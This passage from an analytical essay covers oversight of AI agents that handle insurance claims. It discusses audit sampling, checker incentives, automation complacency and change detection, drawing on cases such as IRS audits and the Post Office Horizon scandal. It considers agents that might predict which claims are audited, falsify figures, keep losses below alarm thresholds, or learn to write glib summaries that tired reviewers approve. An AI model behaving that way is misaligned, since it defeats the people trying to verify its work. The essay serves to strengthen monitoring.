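Real audits miss some faults. Audit sensitivity, s, is the probability that an audit of a faulty claim finds the fault. Each random audit finds a fault with probability s × q, so the limit on the fault rate becomes 3/(s × n). If s is 50 percent, the limit after 300 clean audits is 2 percent instead of 1. Low sensitivity also weakens deterrence, because s × p has to reach g / (g + P). If that ratio is 60 percent and s is 50 percent, even auditing every claim won't deter misreporting.

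### Rare large losses

A low fault rate can still mean a large loss. If the agents can lose $1 million on a single claim, a fault rate of 1 percent allows an average loss of $10,000 per claim, or $100 million a month over 10,000 claims. Suppose each unit in the running example is worth $100,000, so that the 400 units passing through the claims account each month are worth $40 million and the tolerated loss of 35 units is $3.5 million. The insurer already knew that it couldn't overpay by more than the $40 million it pays out, and the 300 clean audits haven't improved on that limit.

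A simple random sample does badly here because it will probably miss a rare, large overpayment. If one claim a month is overpaid by $1 million and the rest are correct, a sample of 300 has a 3 percent chance of including it. The auditors will estimate the loss at zero in most months, and at $33 million in the rare month when they find the overpaid claim and scale up from the sample. These estimates are right on average, but the insurer has a 69 percent chance of losing $12 million over a year without finding a single overpaid claim.

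Stratified sampling divides the claims into groups and samples each at its own rate. Suppose 100 of the month's claims pay more than $10,000 and the other 9,900 pay less. The insurer audits all 100 large claims and a random 200 of the small ones. If the audits are accurate and find no faults, the insurer has lost nothing on the large claims. The fault rate among the small ones is below 1.5 percent, and none can be overpaid by more than $10,000, so their average loss is below $150. The same 300 audits therefore limit the total loss to about $1.5 million a month, or 15 units.

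Value-weighted sampling gives a tighter limit by picking dollars instead of claims. The insurer draws 300 random dollars from the $40 million and audits the claim each belongs to, so a $400,000 claim is a hundred times as likely to come up in each draw as a $4,000 one. If every audited claim is correct, less than 1 percent of the dollars belong to faulty claims. Overpayments are then below $400,000 a month, or 4 units, far less than the 35 the insurer should tolerate. A simple random sample would need 75,000 clean audits, more than seven months' worth of claims, to reach the same limit of 4 units. Even if the value-weighted audits caught only one fault in eight, the limit would be 32, still just low enough to justify keeping the agents if overpayment were their only fault.

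Both methods rely on recorded amounts, so they miss losses that those amounts don't reflect. A wrongly rejected claim has a recorded amount of zero, so value-weighted sampling never selects it, even if it later leads to an expensive lawsuit. The insurer needs a separate sample of rejected claims. It also needs to group payments by policyholder and garage, in case an agent has split a large payment into many small ones.

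### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

The best field evidence on deterrence comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a road with public money. Olken randomly selected 283 of the villages, by subdistrict, for a guaranteed audit. Officials in those villages learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would examine their project and read out the findings at a public meeting. In the other villages, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4 percent.

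Olken measured the effect separately from the agency's audits by sending his own engineers to every village, without telling the villagers in advance. They dug ten holes at random points in each road to measure the sand, rock and gravel, and his surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He compared the estimated cost with what the village had reported. Since some material always blows away or sinks in, his team also built four short test roads with known quantities and measured how much seemed to be missing when nobody had stolen any.

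In villages without the guaranteed audit, 27.7 percent of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages with it. The difference of 8.5 percentage points is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.058), and one alternative analysis reduces it to 4.8 points. When Olken included related works such as culverts and retaining walls, the difference was 9.1 points and statistically significant. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' visits, since villages visited during construction did no better than those that only expected a visit afterwards. Olken estimates that the audits brought a net benefit of about $250 per village.

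Even with a 100 percent chance of an audit, nearly a fifth of the money was still missing. The auditors reported problems in 90 percent of villages, but most were procedural, such as incomplete receipts, and prosecutions were rare. Officials were therefore much less likely to be penalized than audited. Olken's estimates imply that only about 6 percent went missing in audited villages where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose.

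Some misconduct may also have moved to hiring, since the auditors checked the accounts and the construction site but not who got the jobs. About 30 percent of all households had paid work on the road. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have such work, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. Olken considers this suggestive evidence of nepotism replacing theft, though officials under scrutiny might also have hired relatives because they trusted them. An insurer that audits invoices should similarly watch for losses in parts of a claim that its auditors don't examine.

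Olken's use of separate checks for deterrence and measurement is worth copying. The insurer could announce one set of audits and use another, unannounced set to estimate the loss. If it estimated the loss from the announced audits alone, and its agents could tell which claims the auditors would check, the estimate would reflect only how the agents behave when they expect an audit.

### How the United States estimates unpaid tax

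The largest example of estimation is the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) work on the American tax gap, the difference between the taxes people owe and what they pay on time. The IRS bases much of its estimate on random audits. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tax Gap* describes a stratified sample of about 13,000 taxpayers, which includes people whom the agency's usual detection tools might never flag. Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure* describes an earlier round that covered about 46,000 returns and oversampled high-income ones.

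The IRS then corrects for what its examiners miss. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, shows that for 2014 to 2016 this correction raised the estimate of tax lost through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If the correction is right, the audits had a sensitivity of about 52 percent, even though trained examiners carried them out.

The correction uses differences between examiners. If some find much more than others on similar returns, the others have presumably missed something. It can't easily allow for income that every examiner misses, and the IRS doubts that even its best examiners consistently find everything in complex returns. GAO criticized the agency for not studying why examiners miss so much. IRS (2023) gives no standard errors for its projections of the gap because it combines too many methods. Even for deliberate fraud alone,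 GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) gives a wide range of $116 billion to $304 billion a year, using simulations that include undetected cases.

Careful audits are also slow. The estimate for 2014 to 2016 came out in October 2022. For later years, the IRS mostly assumes that people comply as they did in 2014 to 2016, which is how it estimated a gap of $696 billion for 2022 (IRS, 2024). That figure was still in use in September 2026, when *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026) reported that the next one was late.

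Meanwhile the IRS had cut its enforcement and collection staff by 27 percent. KBIA's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports that revenue from audits fell from $10 billion to $6.5 billion in a year, and that the full loss could be larger because audits work mainly by encouraging people to pay voluntarily. A projection that assumes unchanged behavior can't show whether voluntary payment has fallen. The insurer would make the same assumption, and the same mistake, if it applied last year's audit results to agents that the supplier has since updated.

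### Conditions for a valid bound

The limit of 4 units a month holds only if the insurer chooses its sample at random. If an agent can predict which claims the auditors will check, it can handle those properly and neglect the rest. The insurer should therefore draw the sample after the claims close, from a complete list that the agents don't maintain. Some claims can be more likely to be selected than others, but the insurer must know each claim's probability of selection. This is harder if another AI system picks the sample. The IRS has been testing AI models for choosing its research audits, and GAO found that the IRS hadn't finished documenting how they work.

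The auditors also need evidence that the agent didn't produce. GAO notes that people report income more accurately when someone else, such as an employer, reports it to the IRS too. For the insurer, this means getting invoices directly from garages and calling policyholders. The agents' supplier shouldn't choose the auditors either, since a similar arrangement worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat.

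The insurer can measure sensitivity much as Olken did with his test roads, for example by planting 50 claims with known overpayments among the real ones without telling the auditors. If they find 40, their sensitivity is probably at least 68 percent, and the limit on the loss rises from 4 to about 6. Confidence in the combined result falls to 90 percent, because either estimate could be wrong. But the insurer can only plant the kinds of faults it thinks of. If its auditors accept the repair chain's prices as normal, they will catch none of that loss, and the limit won't cover it.

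The last requirement is a cap on the loss per item. Without one, a single undiscovered claim could cost more than any limit a sample could establish. For ordinary payments, the insurer can set the cap, for example by blocking any payment above $10,000 until a person approves it, though this helps only if that person checks the claim.

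## Why do people check less as the reported record improves?

Suppose an adjuster has to approve every payment above $10,000. If one file in ten contains an error, she has good reason to read them all. If only one in a thousand does, she can approve every file unread and almost always be right. So she may stop reading the files once the agents' record starts to look good.

### The price of a careful check

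In 2025, Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described this problem as the human-AI contracting paradox. It arises when an employer can't see how carefully a worker checks the AI's output and can pay only for results. As the AI makes fewer errors, a check is less likely to change the result, so the employer has to offer more for each correct result to make checking worth the effort.

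Say a careful check costs the adjuster $2 worth of effort and raises her chance of catching an error by 0.8. The agents get a share p of claims wrong. If the insurer pays her R for every claim that ends up correct, a check earns her an extra 0.8 × p × R on average. She checks if that comes to at least $2, so

R ≥ 2 / (0.8 × p) = 2.5 / p.

The insurer owes this reward on nearly every claim, because nearly every claim ends up correct. Suppose that a missed error costs it $10,000.

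| Agents' error rate | Reward needed per correct claim | Average saving from a check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25 | $800 |
| 1% | $250 | $80 |
| 0.1% | $2,500 | $8 |

In the bottom row, a check still saves four times what the effort is worth, but the insurer would have to pay $2,500 to save $8. The insurer would give up on checking once the error rate fell below about 1.8 percent, although checks would be worth the effort down to 0.025 percent.

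Better agents can even leave the insurer worse off. At an error rate of 4 percent, it spends about $142 a claim, with about $62 going to pay for checking and $80 lost to errors the adjuster misses. At 2 percent, the loss from missed errors falls to $40, but the pay for checking doubles and the total rises to about $165. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon consider it rational for a firm in this position to limit or delay its use of better AI, prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures. For the insurer, relying on the agents alone becomes attractive at an error rate of 1 percent, when unchecked errors cost it $100 a claim.

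The magazine also advises firms to look for AI with predictable weaknesses. If the agents get 1 percent of all claims wrong, but all the errors are in the 10 percent of claims that involve injuries, the error rate for injury claims is 10 percent. A reward of $25 is then enough, and the adjuster can ignore the other claims.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of the result. If pay rises in a straight line with accuracy and the checker doesn't mind risk, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate schemes can include spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy, or comparisons between checkers. For all of them,

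expected pay ≥ C × log(1/p),

where C depends on how much effort the employer wants. (A checker who dislikes risk needs more.) This minimum grows far more slowly. When p falls from 10 to 0.1 percent, 1/p rises a hundredfold and log(1/p) only triples. But it still has no upper limit.

The theorem assumes that pay can't be negative. If it could be, then at an error rate of 0.1 percent the insurer could pay a flat $2.50 a claim and fine the adjuster $2,500 for every error she let through, though few adjusters would sign such a contract. The proof also requires a single pay rule to work at every error rate, so an employer that knew the error rate p exactly could design a cheaper rule.

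The theorem also covers only pay that depends on whether the final answer is right. The insurer could instead offer a bounty of $2,500 for each of the agents' errors that the adjuster corrects. She would earn it on about eight claims in 10,000, so the bounty would cost only $2 a claim. But the insurer has to know p to set the bounty. If it thought the error rate was 1 percent and offered $250, a check would earn her an average of 20 cents and she wouldn't do it.

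As AI improves, it gets harder to motivate workers by paying for results, even when nobody is checking the AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) models an investment project in which people and AI do different parts. Better AI makes the project more likely to succeed when the worker shirks, so the employer has to pay more to keep the worker from shirking.

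### Planting known errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors. The insurer would pick 2 percent of claims at random, replace the agents' answer with a wrong one, and pay the adjuster a bonus for each planted error she catches. A check then earns her 0.02 × 0.8 × the bonus on average, so a bonus of $125 covers her $2 of effort whatever p is. This costs the insurer about $2 a claim, plus the work of planting the errors and making sure it never pays a claim based on one she missed. Unlike the bounty, the bonus depends on an error rate that the insurer chooses.

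The scheme fails if adjusters can recognize the planted errors. Suppose the planted claims have slightly odd formatting, so an adjuster thinks a normal-looking claim has only a 0.5 percent chance of being planted. Checking such a claim earns her 50 cents on average, and the insurer would have to raise the bonus to $500 to keep her checking. If she can always tell which claims are planted, no bonus will make her check the real ones.

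Yin and colleagues suggest reusing errors the AI made in the past, because a checker can hardly recognize one without doing the check. But the insurer can reuse only errors that somebody has already found. When the agents' own error rate is 0.1 percent, planted errors outnumber real ones by 20 to 1, so adjusters will mostly practice finding whatever the insurer plants.

In simulations of labeling work, the scheme cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 70 to 80 percent. The simulated workers' responses to incentives largely matched the model's assumptions, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would behave.

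### When attention fails

Even people who want to check can stop looking closely at a system that is usually right. Researchers call this automation complacency, and they studied it in fields such as aviation long before AI agents existed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the worry to an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

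Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a well-known experiment on AI and attention, is less clear than its title suggests. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates with strong math skills. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's math, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters had an AI that was about 85 percent accurate, and others had one that was about 75 percent accurate. The recruiters knew which kind they had and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

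Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application than those with the worse one. They were also less accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only on a scale that accounted for their confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the results that recruiters made the right decision 74.4 percent of the time with the better AI, 75.4 percent with the worse one, and 72.3 percent without AI. Recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85 percent if they had accepted all its recommendations, so overruling it made them less accurate overall.

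This result doesn't fit Dell'Acqua's explanation well. In his model, a person who makes the effort always decides correctly, so an AI that is good but not perfect can do harm by discouraging effort. But the real recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they worked alone. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, partly because the descriptions of the AI given to the two groups differed by only a few words. He is more optimistic about the finding on time and effort. An insurer whose adjusters erred as often as these recruiters would lose little if they stopped paying attention, but their approval would also be weak evidence that a decision was right.

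Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, provides stronger evidence of inattention. It can ask its user's permission before it runs a command, and users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone proves little, since most commands are probably safe. So Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the dangerous request came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests.

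The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been more careless than ordinary users. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. And Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with an automated check. Still, a catch rate of 14 percent is far below the 80 percent in the example above.

Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code showed them. They presumably rejected some over taste rather than because they had caught an error. But the contrast suggests that the insurer would get more from asking its adjusters to make a few substantial decisions than to approve every step.

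### What experienced users do

Approval habits also change over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions behind them, the figure was more than 40 percent. Yet the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

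Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. This is plausible, because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and seldom needs to interrupt. But the rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users supervise more closely, because they may be interrupting where they used to refuse. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching mistakes. In 17 percent of them, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone.

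The figures also leave out everyone who gave up on Claude Code before 750 sessions, and those people probably trusted it less. Anthropic would have to know how many faults there were to find out whether experienced users catch more of them or fewer.

People don't necessarily supervise difficult work more closely. In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 percent on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

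Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces plans, explanations and requests faster than anyone can absorb them. The person in charge gets tired, relies on shortcuts such as trusting a fluent summary, and slowly loses the skills that checking requires. (*The Institutional Window*, a 2026 paper, makes a related point about skill with a formal model: *The Institutional Window* (2026) finds that people must work more cases themselves as AI gets more reliable, because it gives them fewer failures to learn from.)

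Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine judges a finished document, while an agent's supervisor has to follow a plan as it unfolds and authorize actions along the way. The difference is real, but their evidence includes self-reports and early studies, so it is hard to say how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

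They also describe how inattention could make the agents worse. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train on it. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents will learn to write confident, simplified summaries, which make errors even harder to notice.

### The checking loop

These effects can reinforce one another. When people check less, they find fewer faults. The record then looks better, which seems to justify checking even less.

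Suppose the insurer's agents mishandle 200 of 10,000 claims every month and never improve. The insurer starts by carefully checking half of the claims. As the number of known faults falls, it assigns fewer people to checking, and those who remain take less care.

| Month | Claims checked | Share of faults caught in a check | Faults found | Faults found per 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5,000 | 80% | 80 | 1.6 |
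| April | 2,500 | 60% | 30 | 1.2 |
| July | 1,250 | 40% | 10 | 0.8 |
| October | 500 | 20% | 2 | 0.4 |

By October, the board sees 2 faults a month instead of 80, while the number it misses has risen from 120 to 198. If the board counts only the faults it knows about as the loss, the share of the loss missing from its reports, h, rises from 60 to 99 percent, and the ceiling of 35 / (1 − h) rises from about 88 a month to 3,500. That is more than the 400 a month that passes through the claims account, so the fallback no longer limits the loss.

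A sensible manager would look at faults found per 100 checks, a rate that doesn't fall merely because the insurer checks fewer claims. But the rate does fall, by three-quarters in this example, when the checkers take less care. The manager may go on mistaking that fall for an improvement. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, because they verify its work in a biased way and experiment too little.

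Checking less is sometimes the right decision. Suppose a missed fault costs the insurer $500, a careful check costs $2, and careful checkers catch 80 percent of faults. Checking then saves money as long as more than 0.5 percent of claims are faulty. At the true rate of 2 percent, a $2 check saves $8 on average, so the insurer in the table should have kept checking. But if the agents had really improved and only 0.5 percent of claims were faulty in October, careful checkers would also have found faults in 2 of 500 claims. A check would then save only what it cost, and routine checking would lose money if the agents improved any further.

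The October figures fit both explanations equally well, so the insurer needs other data to tell them apart. The most direct test is to plant errors in the checkers' work. If the insurer plants 100, careful checkers will catch about 80 and careless ones about 20. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries and suggest that a checker who misses one should get a break, a different task or retraining.

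The insurer can also tell the two apart through random audits by experienced adjusters. If the monthly sample stays the same size when the insurer cuts its routine checks, and the adjusters remain equally careful, a fall in the faults they find is good evidence that the agents have improved. The insurer should keep the sample even after the agents improve, or it would be slow to notice if they got worse again.

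Records of how people check are weaker evidence but easy to collect. Mitchell and colleagues would be suspicious if reviewers spent less time on each item while approving just as many, if they spent no longer on complicated items than on simple ones, or if they stopped asking for more information when the stakes rose. None of these signs is conclusive, because a skilled adjuster also gets faster with practice. And if the insurer rewards long reviews, adjusters will learn to leave files open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that an employer could misuse.

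### Cheap work and expensive checks

So far, a check has cost $2 of effort, which is realistic only for simple claims. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around the difference between the cost of doing a task and the cost of verifying it:

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth is known / expert's experience

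A firm automates a task when an agent can do it for less than a person. It can afford to verify the work when verification costs less than the most it would pay for safety. More computing power and data make agents cheaper but don't directly make verification cheaper. Experience speeds up an expert's checks, though it may raise her wage by even more.

The insurer might learn the truth about a broken windscreen within days but wait years for the truth about a neck injury. Suppose settling an injury claim costs $120 with a human handler and $200 with an agent. Verifying the settlement costs $400, but the insurer would pay at most $150 for verification. If computing power doubles, the agent's cost falls to $100 and the insurer gives it the work. The insurer still won't pay $400 for verification, so nobody verifies the settlements.

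Catalini and colleagues use the term "verifiable share" for the part of agents' potential work that is both worth automating and affordable to verify. They expect firms to deploy agents outside this share too, because each firm keeps the savings while other people bear part of the risk. An insurer that skips verification can charge lower premiums for a while, and competitors that still verify may have to follow.

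They also define a measurability gap, which is the share of all tasks worth automating minus the share that people can afford to verify. The gap can be misleading because it ignores whether the two shares cover the same tasks. If agents did half of all tasks and people could afford to verify only the other half, the gap would be zero even though nobody could afford to verify any of the agents' work. The verifiable share would also be zero, which correctly reflects this lack of verification.

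The model's gloomy predictions depend on several assumptions. Catalini and colleagues treat human time as the limit on verification and argue that AI checkers would share the agents' blind spots. They also assume that people become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating that work reduces the supply of future checkers. As they acknowledge, better tools for observing agents could lower the cost of verification, and so could realistic simulations for training people.

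The least convincing assumption is that unverified work only wastes resources. Agents that settled 99 percent of claims correctly would be useful to the insurer even if nobody checked them, though the insurer wouldn't know how useful.

In the model, each kind of task is also either verifiable or not, which leaves out random sampling. Checking a sample takes much less work than checking every case, but it doesn't reveal the truth about a neck injury any sooner.

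## Will the loss be found while leaving is still possible?

An insurer that waits years to learn how its agents handle injury claims may find out only after its last human handlers have left. As evidence of the loss builds up, the insurer becomes less able to stop using the agents. The fallback can limit the loss only if the insurer gets good evidence while it can still switch back.

Suppose the insurer already loses the tolerated 35 a month to the agents and knows it, so it receives 65. Then a further loss begins, which makes leaving the better choice as long as human capacity is intact. Suppose also that human capacity halves every 24 months, somewhat more slowly than Benkard estimated Lockheed's experience did.

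### How soon can monthly results reveal a loss?

Suppose the insurer's monthly results already vary with a standard deviation of σ = 5. A further loss of μ = 5 a month is then no larger than the swing in an ordinary bad month. A manager who judges each month separately and accepts one false alarm every 120 months on average can react only to a shortfall of 12 or more. She would take about 12 months on average to notice a loss of 5 a month, and about 34 months to notice a loss of 2.5.

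She would do better to add up the evidence. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, describe the standard way to do this, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. To look for a loss of 5, the manager keeps a running total:

1. She works out how far the month's result fell short of the usual 65.
2. She subtracts half of the loss she is looking for, which is 2.5.
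3. She adds the answer to the running total, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative.
4. She raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold, here 24.

Results of 62, 58, 66 and 59 would give totals of 0.5, 5, 1.5 and 5. If nothing is wrong, the total tends to fall by 2.5 a month, so it stays near zero. With a loss of 5, it tends to rise by 2.5 a month and reaches 24 in about 10 months.

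The threshold depends on γ, the average number of months between false alarms. Setting it at σ² ln(γ)/μ guarantees an average of at least γ months. Since the total rises by μ/2 a month once the loss begins,

months to detection ≈ 2σ² ln(γ) / μ²

loss before detection ≈ 2σ² ln(γ) / μ

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, when false alarms have to be very rare, no method has a shorter worst-case average delay than this.

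By these formulas, a loss that accrues half as fast takes four times as long to find and adds up to twice as much by then. With γ = 120, the insurer finds a loss of 5 a month after about 10 months, when the total has reached 48. It finds a loss of 2.5 a month after about 38 months, when the total has reached 96 and only a third of the human capacity remains.

### Where the simple formula goes wrong

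These delays are longer than necessary for an insurer that can tolerate a false alarm every ten years. At a threshold of 24, false alarms would come more than 200 months apart, so the insurer can lower the threshold and still keep them 120 months apart.

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study a sharper pair of formulas. Let I = μ²/(2σ²) be the average evidence that one month supplies, and let A be the threshold, measured in the same units. Then

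months between false alarms ≈ (e^A − A − 1) / I

months to detection ≈ (e^(−A) + A − 1) / I

Ramtin and colleagues prove that these older approximations become exact as false alarms get rarer and the change gets fainter. To use them, the insurer finds the value of A that makes the first line equal 120, then substitutes it into the second.

| Further loss per month | Months to find it (simple) | Total loss (simple) | Months to find it (sharper) | Total loss (sharper) | Human capacity left (sharper) |
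|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 48 | 6 | 32 | 83% |
| 2.5 | 38 | 96 | 16 | 40 | 63% |
| 1.5 | 106 | 160 | 28 | 42 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 957 | 479 | 65 | 32 | 16% |

The slower loss still takes longer to find and adds up to more, but the differences are much smaller. Halving the loss from 5 to 2.5 a month multiplies the delay by two and a half and raises the total by a quarter. The total peaks at about 42, for a loss of roughly 1.5 a month, and is lower for slower losses.

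With a loss of 0.5, an alarm comes after 65 months on average. With no loss, one would still come after 120 months on average, so an alarm is weak evidence that anything is wrong. An investigator who found nothing obvious would probably reset the total, and the loss would continue.

Ramtin and colleagues mainly study an adversary who knows how rare false alarms must be and chooses the size of the change accordingly. The detection delay can then grow in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm, and under their measure of damage, the adversary does the most harm at the border between detectable and undetectable changes. The insurer's agents might end up near that border without planning to. If the insurer fixes every loss that sets off an alarm, the remaining losses will tend to be those too faint to set one off.

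The manager also has to decide what size of loss to look for. Lorden showed that she can test a range of sizes at once with little added delay, provided false alarms are rare enough. The formulas' other assumptions, that each month's noise is independent and that the loss starts suddenly at full size, are harder to get around. A loss that grows gradually will usually take longer to find, and a manager who updates the "usual" result every year may absorb the loss into her baseline. If the agents overpaid claims from their first day, the baseline already contains the loss, so there is no change to detect.

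Above all, the loss has to show up in the data. If only half of a loss of 5 shows up, the results drop by only 2.5, and the alarm comes after 16 months instead of 6. By then the insurer has lost 80 instead of 32. If none of it shows up, because the agents falsified the figures or because nobody records the relevant cost, the months before and after the loss starts look the same, and any alarm would be a coincidence.

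### How long do frauds last?

Human organizations also take a long time to find hidden losses. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collects cases its members have investigated of people stealing from or otherwise cheating their employers. *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 of these cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The median was 18 months in the 2016 edition, fell to 12 in 2022, and hasn't improved since.

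| Duration of the fraud | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

These durations come only from frauds that were eventually discovered, so the true median is presumably longer.

The data only partly fit the result on slow losses. False expense claims fit it well, costing a median of $1,900 a month, among the slowest losses in the report, and lasting 18 months. But employees' frauds cost about $6,300 a month and lasted 8 months, while those of owners and executives cost about $20,700 a month and lasted 23. Under the formulas, the faster losses would be found sooner if both groups were equally easy to observe. Executives' frauds probably last longer because executives can override controls and have more say over what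 goes into the records. For the insurer, an agent's control over the records may therefore matter more than the speed of the loss.

Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, and 55 percent of those tips came from employees, so employee tips uncovered roughly a quarter of the frauds. An insurer that replaces its claims department with agents loses most of the employees who might have reported a problem. Customers supplied another 21 percent of the tips, but overpaid policyholders have no reason to complain.

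### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that recorded its branches' takings. Bugs in Horizon made it look as if money was missing. The Post Office believed the records and made the subpostmasters who ran the branches pay for the supposed shortfalls. Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, according to LBC's *Post Office names Fujitsu’s replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system*.

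Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu finally thrown out of Post Office in £500m Horizon replacement deals* includes a timeline of how slowly this came out. The magazine published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, ten years after Horizon was introduced. The Post Office launched an outside review in 2012, and in March 2015 it closed the working group on the investigation a day before a potentially damaging report. A Post Office director admitted to Horizon errors during a High Court case in November 2018.

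A CUSUM on the Post Office's accounts might never have raised an alarm, because subpostmasters were covering the false shortfalls with their own money. The evidence was in their complaints. But anyone who assumes the records are correct will read a complaint about a shortfall as an excuse for theft, and each new case as another dishonest subpostmaster rather than another reason to doubt the system. The insurer would make the same mistake if it settled every disagreement between an adjuster and the agents' case notes by relying on the case notes.

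Ignorance explains only part of the delay. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make such errors. For practical purposes, the Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". More evidence would not necessarily have helped, because the Post Office wasn't acting on what it had. The inquiry may say more about this in its remaining five volumes, which its chair wrote in July were still some months away (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026). Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that at the end of November the police were still waiting for those volumes before setting out their own timetable.

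Leaving has taken even longer. In 2016 the Post Office's chairman spoke of "considerable risk" in changing the system. It later tried to build a replacement itself and gave up after about four years, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*. In 2026 it chose two outside suppliers, in contracts worth £492 million, and it expects to be rid of Horizon by 2030. That is 21 years after the first published stories. (The Post Office replaced the original version in 2010, so it has not been running the same faulty software all this time.)

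The late discovery has also cost far more than new software. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade reports in *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* that Horizon redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants by the end of September 2026.

### How often should the insurer review its results?

The detection lag and the decay of the exit option together determine how often the insurer needs to look. Suppose the cost of going back doubles each time human capacity halves. It starts at K = 5 a month, spread over the insurer's planning period as before, and reaches 10 after 24 months. Let G be what the insurer would gain each month from leaving if going back were free. With a further loss of 5, the agents deliver 60 and human handlers would yield 70, so G = 10. Leaving is worthwhile until the cost of going back has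 grown to equal G, which takes

half-life of capacity × log₂(G / K) = 24 × log₂(10 / 5) = 24 months.

Detection uses up about 6 of those months. If the insurer checks its running total only every R months, an alarm can also sit unread for almost R months. So the longest review interval that leaves exit worthwhile is

R = half-life × log₂(G / K) − detection lag.

Any months the insurer needs to prepare to leave also reduce R. The table uses the sharper formulas for the detection lag and rounds intervals down.

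| Case | Leaving pays until month | Months to find the loss | Longest review interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further loss of 5 | 24 | 6 | 17 months |
| Noise twice as large (σ = 10) | 24 | 16 | 8 months |
| Capacity halves every 12 months | 12 | 6 | 5 months |
| Switching cost starts at 7.5 | 10 | 6 | 3 months |
| Further loss of 2.5 | 14 | 16 | None |

The interval is quite sensitive to the switching cost. If that cost started at 10, going back would cost as much as the insurer could gain, so leaving would not be worthwhile even on the first day. Noise also affects the interval, because by the simple formula the detection lag quadruples when σ doubles. These lags are averages and many alarms will come later, so a careful insurer would review its results more often than the table suggests, and monthly reviews cost very little.

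In the last row, more frequent reviews don't help, because leaving stops being worthwhile before the evidence arrives. One such loss does limited damage, but several can add up. Suppose the insurer finds a loss every 16 months, and a new loss of 2.5 begins each time. At the first alarm the total loss is 37.5, but the higher cost of going back has raised the tolerated loss to 37.9. At the second alarm the total is 40 and the tolerated loss is 42.6, and at the third they are 42.5 and 50. The insurer is right to stay each time, even though after four years it is losing 42.5 a month.

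It can avoid this by accepting more false alarms. With one every 24 months instead of every 120, it would find a loss of 2.5 after about 7 months and could leave up to 6 months between reviews. An alarm can trigger an extra round of random audits rather than an immediate exit. If those audits take little work, a false alarm every two years is a minor burden.

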